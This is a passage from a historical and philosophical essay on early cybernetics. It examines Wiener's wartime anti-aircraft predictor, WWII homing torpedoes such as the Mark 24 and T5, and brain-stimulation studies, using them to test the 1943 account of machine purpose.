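Wiener then calculated the best weights for course 303 and compared his predictions with those of the memory-point method. His were closer to the aircraft 90 times out of 134, but they scored only 43 hits to the memory-point method's 41. This was also the easiest possible test, since the weights came from the same flight they were predicting. When he used those weights on course 304, the statistical method scored 48 hits and the memory-point method 53. Wiener noted that his method was "dominated by its bad points". It had greatly reduced the worst errors, at the start of course 303, but not by enough to turn those misses into hits.

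He concluded in his report of December 1, 1942, that predicting twenty seconds ahead from ten seconds of past track gave no "substantial improvement" over the memory-point method or the predictors already in service. In January he sent Weaver a second set of results. For these he dropped the ten-second limit and used the statistics of both flights to correct the sideways errors of a memory-point predictor designed by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories.

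| Method | Hits on course 303 | Hits on course 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory point fixed at the start of the track | 6 | 35 |
| Memory point always ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Fixed memory point with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The correction greatly improved the fixed memory point, but moving the memory point along with the aircraft did slightly better overall and needed no statistics. Wiener did not explain why the ten-second method scored 41 hits on course 303 in December and 22 in January, so comparing methods within a report is safer than comparing them across reports.

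He blamed the result mainly on the twenty seconds, during which an aircraft has a good chance of changing its pattern of flight, whether or not the pilot intends it. Deliberate evasion at high altitude was "much too curved" to be worth predicting. He expected his method to show an advantage at shorter ranges, but there it would compete with light automatic guns that fired tracer shells. Their gunners could see and correct their fire, so they had less need for an elaborate predictor.

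Bigelow had already told Weaver in November that the method had no practical application to fire control at that time, and that he doubted Wiener could bring himself to admit it. Three weeks later Wiener largely admitted it. The fire-control section, by then renamed Division 7, ended the contract in January 1943.

Mindell finds this decision odd, because Wiener's two contracts had cost little more than $30,000, under a third of one percent of the section's spending, and Weaver admired the theory. Mindell wonders whether the committee distrusted a left-leaning Jewish professor with a disdain for secrecy, though he admits the surviving documents do not confirm it. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* offers the plainer explanation that the committee did not consider the work practical enough. The hit counts and Wiener's own advice support this. He wrote that a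 sound design would need records of tens or even hundreds of flights, and that any great improvement would come too late to matter in the war.

### From gunnery to purpose

The ideas in the 1943 paper predate the predictor's failure. Rosenblueth spoke about his work with Wiener and Bigelow in May 1942, at a New York meeting on cerebral inhibition, the brain's suppression of its own activity, sponsored by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity. The July demonstration and the hit counts came later. Wiener had more time for these ideas once the contract ended.

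The ideas came out of the practical difficulty of calculating how a whole anti-aircraft system behaves. The system includes people who watch the target and turn handwheels, and their delays and overshoots affect where the shell goes, so the calculation has to describe them in the same terms as the motors. Wiener later wrote that he had to reduce the parts "to a single basis, either human or mechanical". Engineers already had the mathematics for machines, so the people went into the equations as machines. According to Mindell, Wiener first mentioned the operator as a feedback element in the spring of 1942. In an unsent letter to Haldane that June, Wiener called the behaviourist way of examining an instrument "fundamental in communication engineering".

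Rosenblueth came to feedback from medicine. He had worked with the physiologist Walter Cannon, whose book *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) described how the body keeps its internal conditions steady. His background gave the group examples of feedback from outside gunnery and a way to test the comparison between people and machines, since a damaged nervous system ought to fail the way a badly adjusted machine does. The cerebellar patient in the 1943 paper is an example of such a failure.

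"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not mention anti-aircraft guns. Mindell attributes its philosophical tone and biological examples partly to wartime secrecy. The gunnery problem is still recognisable in the paper's discussion of orders of prediction, which uses the example of a person throwing a stone at a moving target.

The predictor would in any case have made a poor example of a purposeful machine. The method Wiener tested in December 1942 used preset weights and did not compare its predictions with where the aircraft turned out to be, so if they consistently fell short, nothing corrected them. Mindell describes the design differently, as a network that compared its earlier predictions with the target's path and reduced the error. Wiener did discuss something of this kind in his January letter, saying that correcting Bode's prediction by its latest observed error would involve "a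 negative feed-back", but he was proposing an improvement to Bode's predictor, not describing the weighted sum he had tested in December.

Wiener's later description of his predictors as an early form of learning machine needs similar care. In the preface he added to *Cybernetics* (1948) in 1961, he wrote that it was "perfectly possible to devise a computer" that would collect the flight statistics and adjust the predictor by itself, two jobs that he and Bigelow had done themselves in 1942.

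### Enemy pilots and friendly gunners

Galison's account centres on the enemy pilot. In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview about his earlier article of the same name, he contrasts three wartime pictures of the enemy: a racialised monster, an anonymous figure far below a bomber, and Wiener's calculating opponent merged with his machine. Wiener could not question this pilot or see inside the cockpit, so he treated pilot and aircraft together as a black box, a device that an engineer knows only by its inputs and outputs. He then treated his own side's gunner the same way, and afterwards people in general. In the article, as quoted in readers' notes on Hypothesis, Galison calls the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices "indissolubly tied to their genealogy".

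Later events provide some good evidence for his view. By November 1944 the method clearly applied to more than aircraft. That month the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked Wiener whether engineers could account for other mental functions in the same way. Wiener invited him to send a list, and Boring sent one with fourteen functions.

The evidence from the predictor is weaker. Galison presents it as a machine for anticipating a pilot who moves from side to side, but Wiener's report is mainly about aircraft flying roughly straight and level, and Wiener thought deliberate evasion at high altitude was not worth predicting. The mathematics also doesn't separate the pilot from other causes of motion. Galison points out that it made no difference whether a rocking motion came from the pilot, the aircraft's design or a gust of wind. But if the same weights would serve for a gust, a good prediction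 is not evidence that the machine has captured an intention. Galison's interviewer, Sina Najafi, raised a similar objection, that people predict nature without attributing intentions to it. Galison answered that Wiener did not think every prediction represented an intention, only that a good enough predictive machine could reproduce anything there is in intention. Two recorded flights are far too little evidence for that claim.

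Mindell's evidence also suggests a different order of events. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, whose definition of a servomechanism had become standard, visited the army's anti-aircraft research facilities. He wrote to Weaver that "we should know as much as possible" about how a human being performs "as a servo". Weaver's section then paid psychologists at several universities to study operators. A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories traced the loop through a gunner who follows an aircraft with a telescope. The eye and brain detect the difference between the cross-hairs and the target, the muscles amplify it, and the handwheel turns the telescope to reduce it. "This is a negative feedback system", he wrote. Hazen and Ferrell were both describing friendly operators, whom they could question, watch and measure, so the idea of a person as a servomechanism did not depend on the enemy being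 unreachable.

Wiener said little about this tradition. According to Mindell, his writings on cybernetics never cite Minorsky, Black, Bode or Hazen, and rarely cite any work on servomechanisms later than Maxwell's. He almost certainly knew of them, since he had worked in Hazen's circle at MIT and his January letter discusses Bode's predictor at length. Yet in his memoirs he claimed credit for "transferring the whole theory of the servomechanism bodily to communication engineering". This is strong evidence that Wiener's history of the subject was incomplete, but weaker evidence about where he got his ideas, because Hazen's and Ferrell's memoranda circulated inside a secret programme and Mindell does not show that Wiener read them. Wiener visited several of the laboratories that were studying operators, but only after Rosenblueth's talk in New York.

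Galison's account is consistent with much of this. He says in the interview that thousands of engineers understood Wiener so readily because wartime work on radar and feedback had given them the same experience. Haigh (2003), in a review of Mindell's *Between Human and Machine*, instead asks why historians should care about cybernetics at all if engineers had developed these ideas without Wiener and apparently went on using their own versions afterwards. He suggests treating cybernetics as "an intellectual marketing tool and cultural phenomenon".

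Hazen wanted to know how an operator's reactions affected the performance of the whole control system, and Ferrell wanted to prevent jerky tracking. Both treated a person as a component with a measurable response, and neither needed to decide whether the gun had a purpose or only the gunner did. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow raised that question and answered it with the target-seeking torpedo, which had no gunner in its loop.

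## The homing torpedo

The 1943 paper, published in January, used a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as an example. Four months later, on May 14, an American flying boat sank U-640 with such a torpedo, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*. This was the Mark 24, a small electric torpedo that steered towards the noise of a submarine's propellers. Its builders nicknamed it Fido. In September the German navy introduced its own homing torpedo, the T5, which U-boats fired mainly at the escorts of Allied convoys. Engineers and naval analysts recorded how both weapons steered, including when they steered towards unintended targets.

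### How the Mark 24 followed sound

An ordinary torpedo of 1943 ran at a set depth and used a gyroscope to hold a set course, like Hammond's boat with its heading locked. If the target ship turned after the launch, the torpedo still held its course accurately and missed.

The Mark 24 took its error from the target's noise. It was seven feet long and had four hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle, one on each side, one above and one below. Its body partly blocked sound from the far side, so a propeller off to the right produced a stronger signal in the right-hand hydrophone than in the left-hand one. In the design by Bell Telephone Laboratories, the circuit amplified the two signals, turned them into steady voltages and subtracted one from the other. A sensor on the rudder supplied a further voltage that varied with the rudder's angle, and a motor turned the rudder until the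 voltages cancelled out. If *L* and *R* are the strengths of the left and right signals, the result was roughly

rudder angle to the right = *c* × (*R* − *L*)

where *c* is a constant of the circuit. Doubling the difference doubled the angle, and equal signals centred the rudder. The electric dog had also steered by two sensors, but its rear wheel was either straight or fully turned. Engineers at the Harvard Underwater Sound Laboratory, who developed a competing version of the Mark 24, found that all-or-nothing steering would have worked equally well.

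The Bell design contains two feedback loops. One lies entirely inside the torpedo and brings the rudder to the angle that the signals specify. The other runs through the sea. The rudder turns the torpedo, which changes how strongly the noise reaches each hydrophone and shrinks the difference between the signals. The 1943 paper's phrase "signals from the goal" describes this outer loop, the only one that involves the target.

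A similar circuit compared the upper and lower hydrophones to control the torpedo's depth. After entering the water, the torpedo circled at a preset depth until the noise was strong enough for the hydrophones to take over. If it rose above about 40 feet, the preset depth control took over again, which protected ships on the surface. Dickieson, whose group designed the electronics, recalls in *Early 'Smart Bombs' At Bell Labs* that they needed 21 vacuum tubes. He thought the system was electrically "not too complicated".

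*A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development* (Jolie 1978) gives the best account of the combat record. Allied forces launched about 340 Mark 24s, 204 of them at submarines. Those 204 sank 37 submarines and damaged 18. American crews, who had better opportunities for training, made 142 of these attacks and sank 31 submarines. Their success rate was 22 percent, compared with 18 percent for all the Allies and 9.5 percent for attacks with depth charges from aircraft. Tom Pelick, writing for the Naval Submarine League, gives a total of 68 sunk, but he added the 31 American sinkings to a total that already included them.

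### What the authors could have known

The Mark 24 project began with a meeting at Harvard on December 10, 1941. Bell Laboratories froze its design in October 1942, and Pelick reports that the Harvard engineers successfully tested a prototype against a simulated target on December 7 of that year. The first production model arrived in March 1943, and the Navy first used the weapon in combat in May. (Jolie mistakenly dates its debut to July, with the sinking of U-160.) So working prototypes existed when the 1943 paper came out, but the Navy had not yet used the weapon in combat, and the T5 was not used in battle until eight months later.

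The project was secret. The Navy called the Mark 24 a mine to hide what it was, and Dickieson writes that the Germans did not find out until the end of the war what had been sinking their submarines.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow worked close to people who knew about the homing torpedo. Najafi and Galison relate that Wiener volunteered for war research in a letter to Vannevar Bush in September 1940. Bush later headed the organisation that oversaw both the anti-aircraft predictor and the Mark 24, but a different division of the National Defense Research Committee ran the torpedo work. George Stibitz, who supervised Wiener's contract, came from Bell Laboratories, and Rosenblueth taught at Harvard's medical school while other Harvard scientists were building a homing torpedo. None of these connections is evidence that anyone told the three men about the torpedo.

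Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not need to be told about homing torpedoes, because Miessner's book had described them in 1916. Their 1943 paper gives no details of its torpedo, not even what it senses, and the machine whose steering it does discuss follows a light, as the electric dog did. They most likely took the idea from what engineers had been discussing for decades. If so, they had probably never observed the behavior of the type of machine they used as their main example of purpose, even though their paper recommended judging objects by their observed behavior.

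### A chase and a preset course

Suppose a ship lies 1,000 metres due north of a homing torpedo that runs at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, and always points straight at the ship. If the ship stays still, the torpedo arrives after 100 seconds. If the ship flees north at 5 metres per second, the gap closes at only 5 metres per second and the torpedo takes 200 seconds.

If the ship instead moves east at 5 metres per second, the torpedo sets off due north and curves gradually to the east as the ship's bearing changes. Its path is a curve, but the time is easy to find. Let *T* be the time until the hit, and let *a* be the average, over the whole run, of the cosine of the angle between the torpedo's heading and due east. The torpedo's eastward speed then averages 10*a*. By the time of the hit it has travelled as far east as the ship has, so

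10*a* × *T* = 5 × *T*, and therefore *a* = ½

The ship's own movement widens the gap by an average of 5*a*, or 2.5 metres per second. The torpedo closes it at 10 metres per second, so on average the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres per second, and

*T* = 1,000 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 133 seconds

A torpedo on a preset course could instead point 30 degrees east of north, ahead of the eastbound ship. Its eastward speed is half its total speed and matches the ship's. Its northward speed is 8.66 metres per second, so it hits after about 115 seconds. It beats the homing torpedo by 18 seconds because it runs straight to where the ship will be.

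The advantage disappears if the ship does anything else. For each miss, the table gives the closest distance between the ship and the torpedo, treating both as points.

| What the ship does | Homing torpedo | Preset course, 30 degrees east of north |
|---|---|---|
| stays still | hits after 100 s | misses by 500 m |
| moves east at 5 m/s | hits after 133 s | hits after 115 s |
| flees north at 5 m/s | hits after 200 s | misses by about 810 m |
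| moves east for 60 s, then stops | hits after about 106 s | misses by 240 m |

The preset course depends on a forecast by the people who fire the torpedo. The homing torpedo makes no forecast, so the 1943 classification groups it with the amoeba rather than with the cat, which predicts where its prey will be.

The T5 combined the two methods. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, eds., 1946), reports that the U-boat fired it on a gyroscopic course that would meet the ship if the ship held its course and speed. The hydrophones took over once the torpedo was close enough for the ship's noise to stand out from the background. In one trial run of a captured T5, this happened at about 1,500 yards, though the wartime analysts thought the result might have been a fluke. The crew therefore only had to forecast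 the ship's movement well enough to bring the torpedo within homing range.

A homing torpedo cannot catch a ship that flees at least as fast as the torpedo advances. If the ship in the third row fled at 10 metres per second, the gap would never close. The T5 ran at 24½ knots when steered by its gyroscope, but it swung from side to side as it homed, which cut its progress towards a ship to about 19½ knots. The analysts concluded that a ship doing 20 knots or more should be safe from almost every shot except one fired from nearly straight ahead.

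### How much the steering rule leaves open

All four results for the homing torpedo come from the same steering rule, which is to point at the ship. The torpedo has no stored list of turns, and its builders could not have supplied one, because the turns depend on what the ship does after launch. This supports the 1943 paper's description of a machine with a fixed goal but no fixed set of movements. That description fits only the homing part of the run, though, because the Mark 24's circular search and the T5's opening course were preset.

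The steering rule is just as preset as the goal, and in the Mark 24 the two are hardly separate. A torpedo with a gyroscope has a heading, which the crew can change before firing, and a rule for holding whatever heading they choose. The Mark 24 had no such setting for its goal. If a mechanic had swapped the wires from the left and right hydrophones, the torpedo would have turned away from noise, and an observer would have said that it had a different goal, even though the mechanic had changed only the steering rule.

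The rule, the torpedo's speed and turning circle, and the ship's movements together determine the torpedo's route. American analysts relied on this in the autumn of 1943, when they had no T5 to examine. They assumed values for its speed, turning circle and hydrophone sensitivity, then drew its probable paths by hand from sets of transparent templates. The ship's captain could change the torpedo's path by turning, stopping or running, but the torpedo could not have taken a different path in the same circumstances.

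Some of its behavior could still look like determination to a sailor on deck. A T5 fired from ahead of a ship usually could not turn tightly enough to hit on the first pass. It passed the stern and circled until its hydrophones picked up the propellers again, and the analysts calculated that it would hit by the third pass at the latest. But the U-boat's crew had chosen this response with a switch. One setting kept the torpedo in its tightest circle whenever it lost the sound. The other returned it to its original course after several seconds without a signal, which suited shots from behind the ship, where a circling torpedo would have fallen too far back to catch up.

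When the Navy ran captured T5s against towed noisemakers in October 1944, the torpedoes swung from side to side far more widely than the analysts had predicted, often until the noisemaker was directly to one side. A postwar study of the electronics found the cause. With ordinary ship noise, the rudder reversed when one hydrophone channel exceeded the other by two or three decibels. With a very loud, clattering noisemaker close by, reversing it took a difference of more than 12 decibels, which the two channels never reached. The torpedo therefore kept turning until the signal weakened enough for the steering to work again. No one had programmed these swings, but they were still a fixed consequence of the circuit. A machine's route can therefore surprise people without the machine having chosen it.

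Something can follow an unprogrammed route without having a purpose. A river reaches the sea by a route that nobody stored in it, and changes course if a landslide blocks the valley. The 1943 scheme excludes the river because gravity supplies the energy. The torpedo, by contrast, uses its own battery power to reduce an error, and does so again whenever the target moves. The 1943 argument has to rest on this feedback, because the torpedo has no more choice of route than the river has.

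### The sound, the ship or the enemy

The 1943 definition of a goal requires an object outside the machine for it to reach. For a homing torpedo, that object could be the loudest sound, a ship or the enemy. The three usually coincided when a T5 hit an Allied escort that had no decoy, so we have to look at the torpedo's failures to tell which one was its goal.

Pelick relays a report from the Harvard test engineers that an early prototype of the Mark 24 began homing toward a distant passing fishing boat soon after they fired it, and they lost it. A fisherman is said to have found it on the seabed after the war, with its homing system still working. In another incident, a homing torpedo chased the British warship HMS *Biter*, which inspired the line "BITER bitten by FIDO". Neither vessel was an enemy, but the torpedoes had no equipment that could detect that.

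Homing torpedoes could also steer towards friendly vessels, so the navies based their precautions on where their own vessels were likely to be. The Mark 24 stayed at least 40 feet below the surface, which kept it away from Allied ships but also protected surfaced German submarines. Allied aircraft also avoided dropping homing torpedoes when working with surface escorts. The T5 ran for 500 metres before its hydrophones could affect the steering, which helped to stop it from turning back towards the U-boat that fired it.

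The Mark 27, nicknamed Cutie, was a slightly modified Mark 24 that American submarines fired at enemy escorts. Engineers replaced the Mark 24's depth ceiling with a floor, so that the torpedo would stay away from the submarine below and attack ships above. Submarines fired 106 of them, and 33 hit, sinking 24 ships and damaging nine. The homing method was the same as the Mark 24's, and the hydrophones followed whatever noise they picked up within the depth limits, so selecting an enemy target depended on the launch and those limits.

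"A ship" is a more plausible description, and the Allies tested it by towing noisy decoys. The American version, FXR, was a pair of parallel bars or pipes that struck each other as water rushed between them. A ship towed it about 200 yards behind. The Mark 4 model was 20 to 25 decibels louder than a typical destroyer escort at one of the frequencies tested, or 100 to 300 times the sound power. The British system, Foxer, originally used two noisemakers side by side.

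The Navy watched 20 runs by captured T5s in the trials of October 1944. The Mark 4 noisemaker gave good protection, and an earlier model did equally well except in one run when its output was erratic. If the ship was doing 15 knots or more, the torpedo could not overtake the noisemaker and swung back and forth behind it, without going on to the real ship 200 yards ahead.

The noisemaker decoys sometimes failed in combat. The analysts counted 51 probable T5 hits by the end of the war in Europe, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships, and seven of those ships were towing decoys. They had no record of most of the torpedoes that missed, so these figures do not give the decoys' success rate. At least two of the seven ships probably took what the analysts called direct hits, in which the torpedo ran into the ship while steering for the decoy behind it. This could happen when the submarine was almost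 directly ahead, because the ship then lay between the torpedo and the decoy. The U-boat's crew got the hit they wanted, though the ship had not been guiding the torpedo.

Quiet ships were also hard for the torpedo to find. Its homing range on a ship at 7 knots was about a fifth of its range on one at 15 knots. The motionless ship in the worked example would therefore have been a poor target for a real T5, unless it kept some noisy machinery running. Of the T5s that hit anti-submarine ships, 63 percent struck near the stern, where the propellers are.

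One could argue that the torpedo's goal was a ship, since decoys fool animals too. A duck that lands beside a wooden duck was looking for company, not painted wood. This argument is reasonable for ducks, because they may fly off after a closer look, and their behavior would then distinguish real ducks from wooden ones. The T5's steering never distinguished ships from noisemakers, and the analysts expected a torpedo that ran over a noisemaker without finding a ship to circle back and chase the noisemaker again.

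German acoustic torpedoes did have one component that responded to something more like a ship. The analysts reported definite evidence of a magnetic attachment to the exploder, which let the crew set the torpedo to run up to ten feet below a ship's keel. The attachment had no known effect on the steering, however, so the torpedo would not turn away from a noisemaker because there was no hull. Allied engineers considered surrounding the noisemaker with a magnetic field to set off the torpedo there. If we call the pursuit of a noisemaker a mistake, we are judging it by what the U-boat's crew wanted. Whose goal a machine pursues is a further question, which the thermostat raises more sharply.

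The torpedo's behavior best supports the loudest sound as its goal. Jolie writes that the acoustic weapons used in the war listened for a sound and then "indiscriminately attacked the source", and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy's Use of Torpedoes* describes the homing torpedo as one that "attacked what it heard". But "loudest" has to mean strongest at the hydrophones, not most powerful at the source. The T5 was most sensitive to frequencies around 27½ kilohertz, above the range of human hearing. Its hydrophones faced forward, and their response to sound from behind was 42 decibels weaker than their best. A ship in front could therefore outweigh a much louder noisemaker behind. This danger had led the British to tow two noisemakers. If the torpedo passed over one and lost it astern, the other would still be far enough to the side to draw it away from the ship.

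Two noisemakers also create a difficulty for the 1943 definition. An approaching torpedo could steer for a point between them, which the analysts called the "acoustic center of gravity". There was no object at that point and no sound came from it. As with the electric dog between two lamps, the steering rule predicts the path but the supposed goal does not. Once the torpedo came closer, one noisemaker would usually dominate, and the torpedo would again steer for "the loudest sound".

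Engineers could make "a ship" a more accurate description of the torpedo's goal by changing what it responded to. The American Mark 32 sent out pulses of sound and steered by the echoes, so it could find a submarine with silent propellers. General Electric's version turned hard to port when no echo came back and hard to starboard when one did. Delays in the electronics and the way the torpedo moved shifted its aim from one end of the submarine towards the middle. Echoes also came back from the surface, the seabed and the wakes of ships. A competing design from Harvard screened these out by their Doppler shift, the change in pitch that movement gives to an echo. Only about ten Mark 32s were complete when the war ended, all to General Electric's design, and none saw combat. A torpedo with the Harvard circuit would have ignored many things that were not moving vessels, but it would have received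 much the same echo from an Allied submarine as from a German one.

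## The glass of water and voluntary action

Engineers could explain everything a homing torpedo did without using the word "purpose". Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used it anyway, and the nearest thing to an argument for doing so in their 1943 paper is a short passage about lifting a glass of water. Having granted that their definition of purpose was vague, they turned to voluntary action as a case in which purpose was beyond doubt. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

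1. We get the concept of purpose from our awareness of our own voluntary activity.
2. In a voluntary act, we select a purpose and not a movement. A person who decides to drink does not order certain muscles to contract in a certain sequence. She only has to "trip the purpose", as one might trip a switch, and the movements follow automatically.
3. This is "a physiological fact". It explains why physiologists cannot produce a voluntary act by stimulating the motor cortex, the strip of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. The current sets off the pathways to the muscles but "does not trip a purpose".
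4. Some machines also reach a goal without a stored sequence of movements, because signals from the goal guide them.
5. Those machines are therefore purposeful too.

Rosenblueth and colleagues state the first three steps explicitly. The fourth comes from their later account of feedback. The "therefore" in the fifth is a reconstruction, because they move from the glass of water to machines without explaining how the two are connected. They assert that some machines are intrinsically purposeful, and the only conclusion they draw from the passage is that the concept of purpose is useful and worth keeping.

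Calling the second step a physiological fact was premature. People notice that they can decide to drink without thinking about their muscles, but this is introspection, and no physiologist had measured it. Introspection is also odd evidence in a paper whose method studied only inputs and outputs.

### Choosing and carrying out

It does not follow from these steps that a torpedo acts voluntarily. Even if every voluntary act is goal-directed, some goal-directed behaviour may not be voluntary. The pupil narrows in bright light and widens in dim light, which keeps the amount of light on the retina within limits. This is negative feedback and needs no stored sequence of movements, but nobody decides to do it.

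In the glass example, a person decides to drink, and then her arm brings the glass to her mouth. In the torpedo, only the arm's movement has a counterpart. The nearest thing to the decision is the launch, which the crew decide on.

Rosenblueth and colleagues apply "voluntary" only to people, but "purposeful" to people, animals and machines. They discuss the torpedo just after the glass of water, suggesting that a machine can share whatever makes a voluntary act purposeful. This is plausible if what makes the act purposeful is how the arm carries the glass to the mouth. But on their own account, we voluntarily select the purpose, and they do not explain how we select it. Richard Taylor later argued that their account left out a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

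The second step also has apparent exceptions. A pianist who practises a fingering has selected a movement, and so has a patient who bends one finger because a doctor asks her to. One can reply that bending the finger is then the goal, and that the patient still doesn't choose the muscles. Wiener made this more careful claim in *Cybernetics*. Most people do not know which muscles they use to pick up a pencil, he wrote, and few anatomists could pick one up by consciously willing each contraction in turn. What we will is to pick the pencil up. After that, the amount by which we have not yet picked it up shrinks at each stage, and this part of the action is "not in full consciousness". This form of the claim is hard to dispute. It distinguishes a person's aim, which can be a movement, from the muscle contractions that bring it about.

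Later readers have tended to merge the aim of an action with the way the body achieves it. Pickering credits the 1943 paper with an analysis of purposeful behaviour that covers everything from servomechanisms to "intentional action in general", and says that it "erased the difference" between machines, animals and humans. This is a good description of what cyberneticians hoped to do, but the paper analyses only how people carry out an intention, and it stresses deep differences in structure between organisms and machines. Wiener encouraged the broader reading in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he recalled that the three of them had conjectured that "the mechanism of voluntary activity was of a feedback nature". The 1943 paper had made that suggestion only about the control of movement.

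### What an electrode can set off

The third step is the claim that an electrode in the motor cortex produces movement without purpose, which experimenters can test. The result depends partly on how long the current lasts. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig used brief pulses and saw only twitches. Graziano, Taylor and Moore point out in *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex* (2002) that three years later David Ferrier used longer stimulation and saw coordinated, apparently "purposive" movements. Most later experimenters used bursts of less than 50 milliseconds and again saw twitches.

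Graziano and colleagues lengthened the burst of current to 500 milliseconds, about as long as a monkey takes to reach for something. They tested 341 sites in the brains of two monkeys, 324 of them in the motor cortex or the neighbouring premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. At 279 of the 324 sites, or 86 percent, the current brought some part of the body to the same final posture each time.

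Stimulating one site made the monkey's left hand close into a grip, turn towards the face and move to the mouth, which opened. The hand reached the mouth from any starting position. Stimulating another site brought the elbow to a half-bent position. If the arm started out straight, the current activated the biceps, which bends the elbow. If the arm started out fully bent, the same current activated the triceps, which straightens it. The stimulation therefore did not activate a fixed set of muscles, and Rosenblueth and colleagues made a similar point about a person who selects a purpose.

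The monkeys were evidently not trying to make these movements, though. A monkey reaching for a piece of fruit broke off when the current came on, moved its hand to the posture for that site, and reached for the fruit again when the current stopped. When the experimenters put an obstacle between the hand and the mouth, the hand pressed against it until the stimulation ended, rather than going round it. At the six sites tested under anaesthesia, the current still evoked the movements, though more weakly and less reliably.

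When an electrical current moves an anaesthetised monkey's arm, the arm does not steer around an obstacle. A Mark 24 torpedo would not have steered around a rock either, so this does not distinguish the two. Both can reach an end state from many starting points. If that is enough for purpose, the monkey's arm has a purpose while the current is on, which few people would accept.

Some of the movements would also have misled an observer. At 50 sites, the neurons responded both to a touch on some part of the body and to objects near that part. Stimulating one of these sites made the monkey shut one eye, turn its head away and thrust out its hand, as if to fend something off. When an experimenter threatened the side of a monkey's face, the monkey stayed agitated and went on protecting itself. After the electrical stimulation, the monkeys went straight back to resting or eating. The evoked flinch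 "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which is enough to meet the 1943 definition, but there was no threat and apparently no fear.

Experimenters have since found the same contrast between short and long stimulation in rodents, according to *Distinct hindlimb motor cortex subregions encode forward and backward hindlimb movements*. Researchers still dispute what the long stimulation specifies. Capaday (2022), in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, recorded from 8 to 12 forelimb muscles in anaesthetised cats and found that bursts of 50 and 500 milliseconds activated the same muscles. He concluded that the current switches on a combination of muscles and does not control the limb's path. A limb could then end up in the same place from different starting positions, much as a door with a spring closer swings shut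 from any angle. This is hard to reconcile with the monkey whose elbow used different muscles from different starting positions. But the cats were under ketamine, and Graziano and colleagues show muscle recordings from only one site.

A monkey also cannot report whether it meant to move. Surgeons who remove brain tumours often stimulate an awake patient's brain first to find out which areas to spare. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) studied seven patients during such operations in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, and Yong (2009) describes the results in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*. When the researchers stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, the patients felt a strong desire to move an arm, a hand, a foot or their lips, but did not move. Without prompting, they used words such as "will" and "wanting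 to". Stronger currents convinced them that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. One patient first felt a desire to lick his lips and then, at a higher current, said that he had talked, and asked what he had said.

Stimulating the premotor cortex had the opposite effect, making the patients move without knowing it. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but when the surgeons asked, he said he had felt nothing. Stronger currents produced larger movements, which the patients still did not notice.

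The premotor result is what we would expect from the third step, and the parietal result supports the idea behind that step, that an intention to move involves something other than the pathways to the muscles. But the parietal result does not fit the claim that once we trip a purpose "the reaction follows automatically", because the patients had the intention and no movement followed. They also reported wanting to move a part of the body, not wanting a result of the movement, so their reports do not show that people select purposes instead of movements.

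An earlier experiment comes closer to the 1943 description. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare voluntary movements. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a weak current produced an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract. But according to Yong, these urges felt irrepressible and foreign to the patients' own will, whereas Desmurget's patients felt that the intention was theirs.

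The 2009 study had only seven patients, and there are other reasons to be cautious about it. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. This experiment did not repeat Desmurget's, because most of his sites lay further to the side and his stimulation lasted four seconds instead of half a second. In the one patient whose site was close to the area stimulated magnetically, a nearby tumour might have reorganised the surrounding brain.

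Desmurget's patients may have failed to notice their movements because the current disrupted their awareness, not because the movements lacked a purpose. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* reports experiments in which awake patients carried out a voluntary task with one hand while surgeons stimulated the brain. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or an area that handles touch stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that they had stopped.

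### Purpose tremor

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had better evidence from illness. By 1942 Wiener and Bigelow suspected that voluntary movement depends on feedback, and they knew that feedback that is too strong makes a machine swing out of control. Wiener recalled that they asked Rosenblueth whether there was any condition in which a patient attempting an act such as picking up a pencil overshoots, then swings back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, and that it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain below the main hemispheres.

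This was a fair test of the idea because the two men had predicted the tremor before they learned that it existed. Wiener called it a confirmation of their hypothesis about "at least some voluntary activity". The patient in the 1943 paper has this tremor. Her hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears her mouth, but she shows no obvious trouble at rest.

Wiener contrasted the cerebellar patient with one who has lost feedback. In tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis, damage to the nerves of the spinal cord destroys much of the sense of where the limbs are. Patients with the disease cannot pick up a pencil unless they watch their hands or find some other substitute for this sense. The cerebellar patient still has the sense but, Wiener thought, responds to it in the wrong proportion.

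A delay is enough to produce such swings. Let *x*(*n*) be how far the hand is from where it should be at step *n*, positive on one side and negative on the other. Suppose the brain corrects a fraction *k* of the error, but its information is one step old. Then

*x*(*n*+1) = *x*(*n*) − *k* × *x*(*n*−1)

The table starts with an error of 1 at two successive steps. Its last row uses the same strong correction without the delay.

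| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.25, delayed | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
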